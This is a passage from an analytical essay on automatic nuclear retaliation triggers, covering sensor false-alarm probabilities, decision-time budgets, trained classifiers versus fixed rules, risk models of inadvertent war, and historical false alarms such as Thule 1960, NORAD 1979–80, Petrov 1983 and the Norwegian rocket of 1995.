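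| 5 false alarms a year from each sensor | 0.00095 | 0.001 | About 51% |
| The same, plus a shared fault at 0.05 a year | 0.051 | 0.001 | About 2% |
| The same, during a crisis | 0.051 | 0.1 | About 66% |
| The same crisis, but either sensor is enough | 10.05 | 0.1 | About 1% |

Cutting each sensor's false alarms by a factor of ten cuts coincident false alarms by a factor of a hundred, which is why the second row looks so much better than the first. The third row adds a common-cause failure, which is one fault that corrupts several supposedly independent sources at once, such as a fault in the computer that combines the two sensors' data. With one such failure every 20 years, nearly all the benefit disappears. Better sensors would then help little, because even if they never gave a false alarm on their own, only about 2% of triggers would be genuine.

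The trigger is identical in the first four rows. People chose to require both sensors within 10 minutes, but they didn't choose how often that rule would be wrong, which depends on how often enemies attack and on faults that the designers may not know about. The same trigger can be almost always wrong in quiet years and right two times out of three in a crisis.

People can change the rule when tensions rise, and American planners apparently did. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites the nuclear command expert Bruce Blair, who says that NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, in effect gave political intelligence the same weight as satellites or radar. Any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so in a crisis one sensor could be enough. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable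 its sensors, so in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained outage as a sign of attack.

Lowering the threshold in a crisis is reasonable in principle, since the threshold rule requires less evidence when *p* is higher. But the last row shows how easily the threshold can be set too low. In the example, the crisis makes an attack 100 times more likely, but accepting either sensor alone makes false triggers almost 200 times more frequent. About 1% of triggers are then correct, as in the first row, and a month-long crisis would more likely than not produce at least one false trigger.

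Marsh made a similar calculation for the American warning system, based on about one serious false alarm a year. If a launch required only one sensor, the conditions for an accidental war would arise about once a year, although the President would still have to decide to retaliate. If it required two kinds of sensor, two false alarms would have to overlap for long enough to launch a counter-strike. Marsh calculated that this would happen no more than once in 19,467 years for land-based missiles, and concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under this policy.

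The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Adding the hypothetical shared fault from the table would shorten the expected wait from more than 19,000 years to about 20 years. Marsh's two-sensor calculation therefore shows how rarely both sensors would be wrong by chance alone, but gives little idea of how often they might both be wrong for other reasons.

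Requiring agreement also causes missed attacks. If each sensor independently detected 90% of attacks, both would detect the same attack only 81% of the time. Shortening the 10-minute window would reduce coincidental false alarms, but it could also exclude real attacks, because in Marsh's account the radar may detect a missile more than seven minutes after the satellite does.

### How much time remains for a decision

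The time budget below, in minutes, uses Marsh's figures for the American system in the mid-1980s. It assumes the rule requires both a satellite, which detects the heat of the rocket motor, and a radar, which tracks the missile itself.

| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from launch to impact | 30 | 12 |
| Detection by satellite and first evaluation | 2.5 | 2.5 |
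| Further wait for detection by radar | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| Assessment and conference after that | 1 | 1 |
| Sending the order and carrying it out | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Left for deciding | 13.5 to 20.5 | 2.5 at best |

Three conferences take place during these minutes. In the first, duty officers at the command posts discuss whether the data indicate a threat. The second brings in more senior officers, and the third includes the President. Marsh allows only a minute after the radar detection because the first two conferences can overlap with the wait for the radar if everybody agrees quickly. The three minutes for the order cover encrypting, decrypting and checking it, and then firing. Marsh considers six minutes more realistic, to allow for shock, confusion and denial.

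For a submarine-launched missile, only the most favourable figures leave any time to decide. With the least favourable, the process ends four and a half minutes after impact. A submarine can also launch from closer to the coast or send the missile on a lower path that the radar detects later.

Marsh's figures are forty years old, but the basic limits have changed little. Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), a study of American nuclear command systems, gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles.

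The time left to decide also depends on how much evidence is required. In an appendix, Barrett and colleagues estimate that an American president facing land-based missiles would most likely have about 15 minutes to decide under a two-sensor rule and about 20 under a one-sensor rule. For submarine-launched missiles, the estimates are practically zero under the two-sensor rule and a little over three minutes under the one-sensor rule. A Russian leader would have practically no time in the submarine case under either rule. Requiring only one sensor therefore gives an American president a few more minutes, but the decision rests on weaker evidence.

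The same model can be used to estimate the share of false alarms that would still be unresolved when time runs out. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution, with a mean that is most likely about 3.5 minutes. With that mean, the probability that a false alarm remains unresolved after *w* minutes is *e*^(−*w*/3.5), where *e* is about 2.718. About 0.3% of false alarms would still be unresolved if 20 minutes were available, about 40% if three and a quarter minutes were available, and all of them if there were no time.

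*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats the timing of a warning as a balance between the risks of a false alert and a missed one, given the lead time that the response plans assume. An analyst who is unsure can wait for more evidence until the deadline. If the evidence is still inconclusive then, the system fires or holds according to a default that somebody set in advance.

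A system with a human in the loop holds fire unless a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop fires unless a person stops it. The two can look much the same on an ordinary day, when officers have time to resolve every alarm. They differ when an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline, which is also when the supervisor knows least.

A default to fire is easy to defend for interception, since firing at nothing usually does little harm. For retaliation, it means that failing to disprove an attack counts as proof of one. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, who modelled accidental nuclear war in the 1980s, defined launch on warning roughly as a policy under which officers who can't rule out a threat treat it as real and launch. Marsh objected that NORAD didn't work this way, because people evaluated the data at every step and only the President could order a launch. Marsh made the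 same objection to Bernard Bereanu's model, in which one side's warning system automatically launches its missiles, the other side's sensors detect them, and the other side's missiles launch too.

Marsh's objection was right about the American system, but the models she criticised describe quite well what an automatic retaliation trigger that fires by default would do. In Bereanu's version, the second country's sensors would work perfectly, and its system would respond to a real attack caused by another country's false alarm.

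An advantage of a default to hold is that waiting can show whether a warning was false. Marsh points out that if the system predicts an impact in 10 minutes and the officers are still conferring after 15, there was probably no launch. The drawback is that a country that waits out a real attack has to strike back with whatever survives, such as submarines at sea. Whether this is acceptable is again a judgement about *F* and *M*.

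### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

The triggers described so far are rules that somebody could write down, such as "both sensors within 10 minutes". A trigger can also be a trained classifier. Developers give it many examples labelled "attack" or "no attack", and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. This process sets the boundary between the two categories. Developers choose the examples and the score at which the system responds, but nobody writes the boundary down, and it may be too complicated for anybody to state.

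Whether the trigger is a fixed rule or a classifier matters considerably to the claim that people settle it beforehand. An officer who arms a system with a fixed rule can read the rule and work out what would happen if a meteor appeared during a radar fault. With a classifier, the officer has to test that case to find out, and will probably test only cases that somebody has thought of.

The examples also cover some kinds of launch better than others. Armed forces have records of many missile tests, space launches and, from recent wars, attacks with conventional missiles. A classifier can learn from these what a missile looks like, which is most of what interception requires. But no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so for the most important category developers must rely on simulations, which reflect their own ideas of how an enemy would behave. A test and an attack may also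 look identical at first. In Marsh's account, NORAD treated every test launch as a regular launch until its projected impact point, usually in the ocean, showed otherwise.

A classifier can also overstate the probability of an attack if attacks are rarer in service than in its training data. Suppose developers train one on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it gives a reading a 99.9% probability of being an attack. If that figure is accurate for the training data, *L* is 999. But if only one in 100,000 of the readings it receives in service comes from an attack, the true probability is about 1%. To correct for this, developers need the real frequency of attacks, which nobody knows. If they make no correction, the share of attacks in the training data determines *p*, perhaps without anybody having thought of that share as an estimate of how likely war is.

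Testing can't easily show that the classifier is safe enough. *GW-FALCON* (2026), which describes a neural network for detecting gravitational waves, notes that finding no false alarms above a threshold doesn't mean the true rate is zero, because the observing time is limited. By a common statistical rule of thumb, after *T* years without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*T* a year, with 95% confidence. Ten years without a false alarm therefore can't rule out a rate of one every three or four years. To show that false triggers happen less than once in 1,000 years, testers would need about 3,000 years of realistic data with no false alarms. They could replay old recordings with variations, but these would contain only the kinds of fault that somebody had recorded or imagined. A fixed rule faces the same statistical limit, although engineers can at least examine its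 logic for ways it might go wrong.

A good counterargument is that better classification could improve every part of the calculation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which examines the debate over automated nuclear systems, describes how AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, partly because it can process large amounts of data quickly. Agahi (2026) gives examples in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software might compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect that a sensor is faulty. Detecting faulty sensors would directly address common-cause failures, if the software could catch them.

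In the invented example, a tenfold cut in each sensor's false alarms raised the share of triggers that were genuine from 1% to 51%. Software that halved the average time needed to resolve a false alarm would also help, reducing the share still unresolved after three and a quarter minutes from about 40% to about 16%.

Software can't save much of the time in Marsh's budget, however. The longest wait is for the missile to rise into the radar's view, which software can't shorten. The steps it might speed up, evaluation and assessment, take about a minute and a half in total. New satellites that track missiles in flight might save more time by providing a second kind of evidence sooner. Using a single model to merge data from all the sensors, which is meant to catch common-cause failures, could also introduce one, because an error in the model could make all the sensors appear to agree.

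Supporters of AI in warning systems mostly don't propose connecting it to a trigger. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warnings clearer and so leave time for longer conferences among more decision-makers. Agahi is more cautious, since judging whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context that AI systems may lack. Both expect the benefit to come from giving people better information, and neither relies on the machine to start the response. People might accept the improved warnings too readily, which experiments would need to test. According to Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, bringing AI into nuclear operations is not currently a priority for the Pentagon.

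### Models of inadvertent nuclear war

Several researchers have estimated how often a false alarm might lead to nuclear war. Their models mostly concern leaders deciding under pressure, but they also use how often false alarms occur, how long they last and how much time is available.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data on false alarms to estimate the risk if the superpowers adopted launch on warning during a serious crisis, as there was evidence they would. They concluded that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They did not estimate how likely such a crisis was, so the figure can't be turned into a yearly risk of war. It also depends on leaders treating an unresolved alarm as grounds for launching.

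Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an accident. In the simplest branch, a false alarm leads to war only if officers report it to the national leader as a serious warning and the leader then decides to launch. Other branches cover alarms from a single sensor that remain unresolved during a crisis, and acts of nuclear terrorism that look like an attack by the other country.

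In the model, each kind of false alarm occurs at random at some average rate (a Poisson process). To get the rate of war from one kind of alarm, the model multiplies that alarm's rate by the probability of each other condition required for war, then adds the results for all kinds. If the total is *x* a year, the probability of at least one such war in a year is 1 − *e*^(−*x*), which is close to *x* when *x* is small.

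Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Barrett and colleagues gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times with different values. They assumed that a crisis between the United States and Russia was most likely to occur once in 50 years and would last between 13 and 30 days. The false-alarm rates came from American records for 1977 to 1983.

The average estimate was a 2% chance per year that one of the two countries would launch in response to a false alarm, with 90% of the estimates between 0.02% and 7%. About half of the risk came from crises, although they took up very little of the time. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm periods, the average fell to 1%. Gaining time by keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts cut the median estimate by about two-thirds.

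History provides only a weak check on these numbers. According to the paper, 37 years without such a war, from 1975 to 2012, would be surprising if the yearly risk were above 8%, but the record is compatible with any lower risk.

They acknowledge other weaknesses in the model. The false-alarm data were already three decades old, and NORAD had stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s. The model treats Russian warning systems as equivalent to American ones and most of its variables as uncorrelated. Oddly, it also assumes that officers are more likely to pass each false alarm up to the leader when false alarms are rarer, because there are fewer past cases in which they didn't. This assumption partly cancels the benefit of reducing false alarms, and it comes from the estimation method rather than from anything known about officers.

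Later work has mostly widened the range of scenarios. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* includes a false indication from Russia's "Dead Hand", another name for Perimeter, among the routes to an inadvertent launch. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett's *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018) also covers other paths to nuclear war and collects 60 historical incidents. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman finds the general method promising, partly because it can reveal paths to war that people might otherwise overlook, but thinks a detailed assessment of nuclear deterrence still needs much more research. These models seem more useful for showing which factors matter than for the probabilities they give.

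The weakest input in the 2013 model is the probability that a leader would launch after a serious but false warning. For crises, Barrett and colleagues found no historical case that seemed to apply, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, for an average of one in two. For calm periods, they had one case, in which the Russian leader did not launch, and their formula gave an average of one in three.

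An automatic trigger would set this unknown probability to 1. If it took the leader's place at the last step and everything else stayed the same, the half of the estimated risk that comes from crises would roughly double, and the half that comes from calm periods would triple. The average risk would rise from about 2% a year to about 5%. But that increase depends entirely on two averages with almost no evidence behind them. Automating the decision would add little to the risk if leaders would launch at nearly every serious warning, but it would make an inadvertent launch about 100 times more likely if they would hold back 99 times in 100.

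## The record of missile-warning false alarms

The risk an automatic trigger would add depends on how often serious warnings are false and why people disbelieve them. The best evidence comes from the United States around 1980, when a series of false alarms led the Senate to investigate. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained how the system worked and counted its alarms in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

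Four command posts shared the warning data: NORAD's in Colorado, the Pentagon's, the Pentagon's backup in Maryland, and that of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. In 1979 their duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences, the lowest of the three levels, about plainly harmless events or planned changes to the sensors. They held another 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69. Over the 18 months, the officers therefore had to evaluate a possible attack about once every four days.

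Over those 18 months, four alarms led to the second level, a threat assessment conference. Nobody had ever convened the third level, which would have included the President. NORAD also told the senators that its computers or communications equipment produced a false message two or three times a year, but had kept no record of these before June 1980.

### Sensors that misread the sky

On 5 October 1960 a radar at Thule in Greenland, only days into its service, reported a massive Soviet missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright 2015) gives the reported certainty as 99.9%. The radar had detected the Moon. Its designers expected echoes from a few thousand kilometres away, which return in hundredths of a second. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar had sent out many more pulses. The computer matched the echo to the wrong pulse and calculated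 that a huge object was within missile range.

NORAD went to its highest alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Officers soon realised the report was false, though it is unclear how many minutes this took. In the usual account, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. He was at the United Nations in New York.

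At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American West Coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the conference call and heard NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system". Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have started a higher-level call with Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the country's top general. The officer considered doing so but decided against it, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

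Officials later attributed this alarm to a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made that explanation less likely, partly because the software should have been able to tell falling debris from a missile. He thought the cause might never become clear.

The most famous false alarm happened in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more, up to five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow where officers checked such warnings. The likely cause was sunlight reflected by high clouds into the satellite's infrared sensors, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The Sun, the satellite and a missile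 field in Montana had lined up, as they can near the equinox. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb background light, but that angle also made the reflections much stronger.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) calls this a malfunction. If the sunlight explanation is right, however, the satellite correctly measured a bright infrared source, and the mistake was in the target profile, under which that much light from that place counted as a missile.

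Petrov judged the alarm false because it showed only five missiles, and he expected an American attack to be massive. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while other accounts say he telephoned his superiors to insist that the alarm was false. Either way, he was under pressure, since the General Staff seems to have been calling him for information.

Petrov's judgement was sound and took courage, but it was one check among several, and popular accounts overstate his role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. The computer passed its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. Soviet plans also called for absorbing an attack and then retaliating. On a warning alone, the General Staff would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary command, which would have made the forces ready to strike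 back. The forces would still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

### Faults after the sensors

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Engineers had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), which accompanies a collection of declassified documents, calls that story a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

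In an explanation to Carter attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, Defence Secretary Harold Brown said that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. The officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time from the first test data to NORAD's assessment at eight minutes.

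Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. Accounts conflict on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that none of them had. Wright says that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft, and Kimball (2019) says that both forces were on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the commanders, so his version is probably more reliable, although he was defending his department and suggested reassuring points for the press.

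Historians also disagree about the date of the period's best-known story, in which Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later defence secretary, placed it in November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the evidence better, since that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and produced missile counts made up mostly of twos and zeros.

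NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message to check that its lines worked. The message had the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the screen at the Pentagon's backup post showed 9,000, but nobody convened a conference. Stray twos don't explain the 9,000.

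On 3 June the screens at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. NORAD told SAC it had no sign of any launch, but within about two minutes SAC's duty controller ordered the bomber and tanker crews to start their engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down, but the display then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the alarm began, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. It later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

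Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, which the senators say was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference triggered further procedures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and flew for several hours. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

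Three days later NORAD restored the same computer configuration to look for the fault, and the false attack warnings came back. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD formally rejected the warning in under four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to stand down. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, counts this alarm as a fifth threat assessment conference. That is probably an error, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of the alarm, places it below that level. There is also some doubt about the official cause, because Brown later told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

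SAC's standing instruction at the time was to alert the crews on any indication of a missile attack. This was close to an automatic trigger, with a person carrying out the last step. SAC followed the instruction on both days, even though everybody knew the second time that the equipment was faulty. The senators called this prudent, because bombers had only minutes to escape and starting an engine commits nobody to anything. By the threshold rule they were right, since a false response did little harm. But officers who follow such an instruction add little judgement of their own.

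SAC then changed the instruction to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. A Pacific Command history held by the National Security Archive shows that the Joint Chiefs of Staff went further in June 1980. They ordered that nobody move forces or raise their readiness in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat.

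### Real missiles, mistaken conclusions

Sometimes sensors detect an object correctly, but people or computers draw the wrong conclusion from the data. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, included several missile launches. NORAD's computers plotted a "threat fan" for each missile, the area where it might land. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness, and the President's command aircraft began to taxi. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes because the missiles proved to be heading for Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. Odom thought the duty officers might have been able to avoid the conference but were prudent to call it.

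On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators it looked like a missile from an American submarine. A single missile seemed possible to them because Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with one warhead exploding at high altitude to blind their radars. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

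Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Some specialists doubt that the alarm was as grave as Yeltsin made it sound, and there is no good evidence that Russia prepared to launch anything. The incident is the only case from a calm period that Barrett and colleagues used to estimate how likely a leader is to respond to a serious warning.

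On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a conventional missile, widely identified as a BrahMos cruise missile, into Pakistan. Pakistan's air force tracked it for nearly seven minutes, more than three of them inside Pakistani airspace, until it came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. People familiar with the response told reporters that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to strike back, but held off because something seemed amiss.

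If Pakistan had automated its return strikes to target the launch site of any missile that crossed the border and kept flying inland, the system would have fired. Every reading behind the strike would have been correct, because the missile was real and came from India. But India hadn't meant to attack, and radar can't measure intent, so requiring a second or third sensor to agree would not have prevented the strike.

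The Polish case, on 15 November 2022, shows how attribution can go wrong. During a heavy Russian missile barrage against Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. Journalists citing American intelligence initially reported that the missile was Russian. Poland raised the readiness of some units and considered requesting formal NATO consultations. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders thought it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had missed its target. Ukraine's president at first rejected this, but Polish investigators later reached the same conclusion.

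The mistake would have depended on the automatic response used. A return strike aimed at the point where radar first picked up the missile would have hit a Ukrainian battery defending its country. Pre-planned retaliation that treated any missile landing in Poland during a Russian barrage as Russian would have hit Russia. The type of missile didn't show who had fired it, because Russia and Ukraine both used the Soviet-designed S-300. Officials who waited a day had the wreckage, the radar tracks and time to compare them.

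### A new filter in 2023

People can also create alarms by changing a setting. NORAD's air-defence radars filter out many slow objects so that operators don't have to look at every bird and patch of weather. After a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, NORAD adjusted these filters, which it calls velocity gates, to detect smaller and slower objects. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, said this partly explained why NORAD then detected more objects.

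American fighters shot down the Chinese balloon on 4 February and then, between 10 and 12 February, three more objects over Alaska, Yukon and Lake Huron. President Biden said a few days later that the three were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Such balloons had presumably been drifting over North America for years, but the radar filter and the readiness to shoot had changed.

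National leaders approved these shots one at a time, so this was not a triggered response, but it shows how much a sensor setting can affect what gets attacked. The engineers and officers who widened the gates chose to see more slow objects, and nobody involved set out to fire missiles at hobby balloons. If an armed system had been set to fire at any unidentified object at that height, widening the gates would have changed what it attacked, even though the rule about when to fire stayed the same.

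### Would a trigger have fired?

The Cold War alarms and the Norwegian one can be checked against three possible triggers for a hypothetical system of pre-planned retaliation. The first fires when the central warning computer reports missiles heading for the country. The second fires when any one satellite or radar reports this directly, bypassing the central computer. The third needs direct reports from both a satellite and a radar. None requires a minimum number of missiles.

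| Alarm | Central computer | One sensor | Satellite and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Fires | Fires | Impossible to build, since no warning satellites were in service |
| Oregon radar, October 1979 | Fires | Fires | Holds |
| Test data, November 1979 | Fires | Holds | Holds |
| Soviet exercise, March 1980 | Fires | Fires | May fire, since the missiles were real |
| Failed chip, June 1980 | Fires | Holds | Holds |
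| Petrov's alarm, September 1983 | Fires | Fires | Holds |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | May fire | May fire | May fire, if a satellite covers that sea |

The entries for 1995 are uncertain because they depend largely on how soon the system would have required a predicted impact on Russian soil. The other uncertain entry, for March 1980, also depends on when the system required a predicted impact. It would have responded to the exercise if its trigger fired as soon as North America fell inside the fan of possible impact points, but not if it waited for a firm impact point.

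Where the trigger gets its data matters as much as how many sensors it requires. The last column assumes that the trigger receives data directly from the sensors. If it used the output of NORAD's central computer, the November 1979 alarm might have satisfied even a two-sensor rule, because the test software was designed to simulate a complete attack. At the time, only the satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars sent their data directly to all four command posts. Data from the radars that would track land-based missiles went only to NORAD, so a trigger at SAC would have had to rely on NORAD's processing of that data.

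If the trigger had also required an attack of at least 100 missiles, it would not have caused a launch in response to the Oregon radar, the Soviet exercise, Petrov's alarm or the Norwegian rocket. This minimum would not have prevented a launch in response to the November 1979 alarm or the larger numbers on the screens in June 1980. It would also let an enemy attack with up to 99 missiles without triggering a response.

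A trigger that required both direct agreement between two kinds of sensor and a count of 100 missiles would not have fired in any of these cases, so automatic retaliation need not be as foolish as its critics sometimes suppose. But a rule written afterwards can be made to fit the known cases, and the American figures that Barrett and colleagues used cover only seven years. By the rule of thumb for tests that turn up no false alarms, a trigger that never fired in those seven years could still misfire as often as once every two years and four months.

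### The reasons people gave for disbelief

Direct sensor data was the decisive reason for judging the alarms false in November 1979 and June 1980. Of the reasons people have had for doubting an alarm, it is the easiest to build into a trigger, and the Joint Chiefs in effect made it a rule for people when they changed the procedures in June 1980. Checking the sensor data catches faults that arise after the sensors, but not false alarms caused by sunlight on clouds or by a real rocket that isn't part of an attack.

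Engineers could also program some of the officers' knowledge of how an attack unfolds into a trigger. In the October 1979 alarm, the duty officer noticed that the predicted moment of impact was passing and nothing had happened. In June 1978, a computer error at a radar in North Dakota set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because that radar was among the last in the warning sequence and earlier ones should already have detected the missiles. A trigger could check the order of detections too. It could even have checked whether two command posts were receiving the same numbers, although nobody seems to have thought of that before June 1980, when NORAD had no display of what it was sending.

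The size of an attack is harder to use in judging whether a warning is real. Petrov doubted a warning of five missiles because he expected a real first strike to be much larger. By the same reasoning, the attack shown on American screens in November 1979 was believable, since it looked just like the kind officers had trained for. The Norwegian rocket was alarming partly because there was only one. Each judgement depended on a theory of how the enemy would fight, and the theories conflicted.

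Political calm would be the hardest reason for doubting an alarm to build into a trigger's settings. It made the alarms of 1960 and November 1979 easier to dismiss. Wright observes that officers were sceptical in 1979 partly because relations with Moscow were fairly relaxed, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended that within weeks. In September 1983 tension was high. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise would be cover for an attack. Petrov still disbelieved the alarm, on a night when a trigger that took tension into account would have been more likely to fire than on almost any other in the decade.

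Other reasons depended on facts that no designer would have listed. Technicians were trying to reproduce a fault on 6 June 1980, Norway had sent a letter, and India and Pakistan were not in a crisis when the missile crossed the border. People can connect such facts to an alarm if they happen to know them. On two of those three occasions, though, the knowledge either didn't reach the right person or didn't stop him from acting. GAO wrote that false launch reports like those the radars produced in October 1979 and March 1980 could happen again, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Hart and Goldwater raised the same doubt about people, asking whether anyone could write checklists for every possible scenario and whether training gave officers enough judgement to depart from them.

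### How close did any of these come to war?

Many officials and some scholars think these false alarms show that the safeguards worked. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. The equipment failed, but people corrected the error, and starting the bombers' engines was many steps short of an attack. Brown concluded from the November 1979 alarm that human judgement could override computer mistakes. No American alarm reached the conference that would have included the President. In the Petrov case, the satellite warning would have had to pass through several layers of command before any launch, and Soviet doctrine was to wait for explosions.

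This seems right about the incidents themselves. GAO did write that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", but its report gives little evidence for that beyond the alerts. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter to complain about the November alarm, calling such errors "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* describes the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, took the worry more seriously and warned of complacency, since false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence".

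Hart and Goldwater's reassuring verdict doesn't carry over to an automatic system, however, because the safeguards they praised were mostly people. They were confident because trained personnel evaluated the data at every step and only those personnel could order a response. They also recommended keeping the job of deciding whether an attack was under way separate from the job of responding to it, and an armed trigger combines the two.

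People also made mistakes. In June 1980 they took half an hour to end an alarm that all of them had disbelieved within minutes, and they launched an aircraft after learning that there was no threat. The senators noticed "an air of confusion" and wondered whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. So the record gives some support to the view that officers under pressure follow procedure much as machines do. But unlike the machines, they could telephone each other and ask what the other screens were showing. After 3 June the command centres opened a secure telephone link so that people could override false computer data more quickly. The link was to stay in place until a review of the system was complete, according to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to the defence secretary.

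Critics reply that the circumstances were favorable. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these accidents, argued that officials might have launched bombers or done worse if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or come when relations with Moscow were tense. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) puts the number of Soviet missile tests at 50 to 60 a year in the early 1980s. Sagan also thought that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting that the command system had deeper faults.

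If 55 launches a year were spread evenly, the chance that one would begin during a given 33-minute alarm would be about one in 300. That is small, but not negligible if serious alarms come two or three times a year. It overstates the danger to a two-sensor trigger, because most tests would soon have shown an impact point far from North America. A crisis seems more likely than a coincidental launch to complicate an alarm, since a crisis can last for weeks and would affect every alarm during it.

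### Gaps in the record

Nobody can rerun these false alarms with a machine in charge, and the table relies on invented triggers. A government that built a real one would choose its own thresholds, probably more carefully, and would keep them secret. People might also behave differently if they knew a trigger was armed. NORAD's engineers might never have tested software on a live system that could launch missiles, or they might have trusted its safeguards and tested it anyway.

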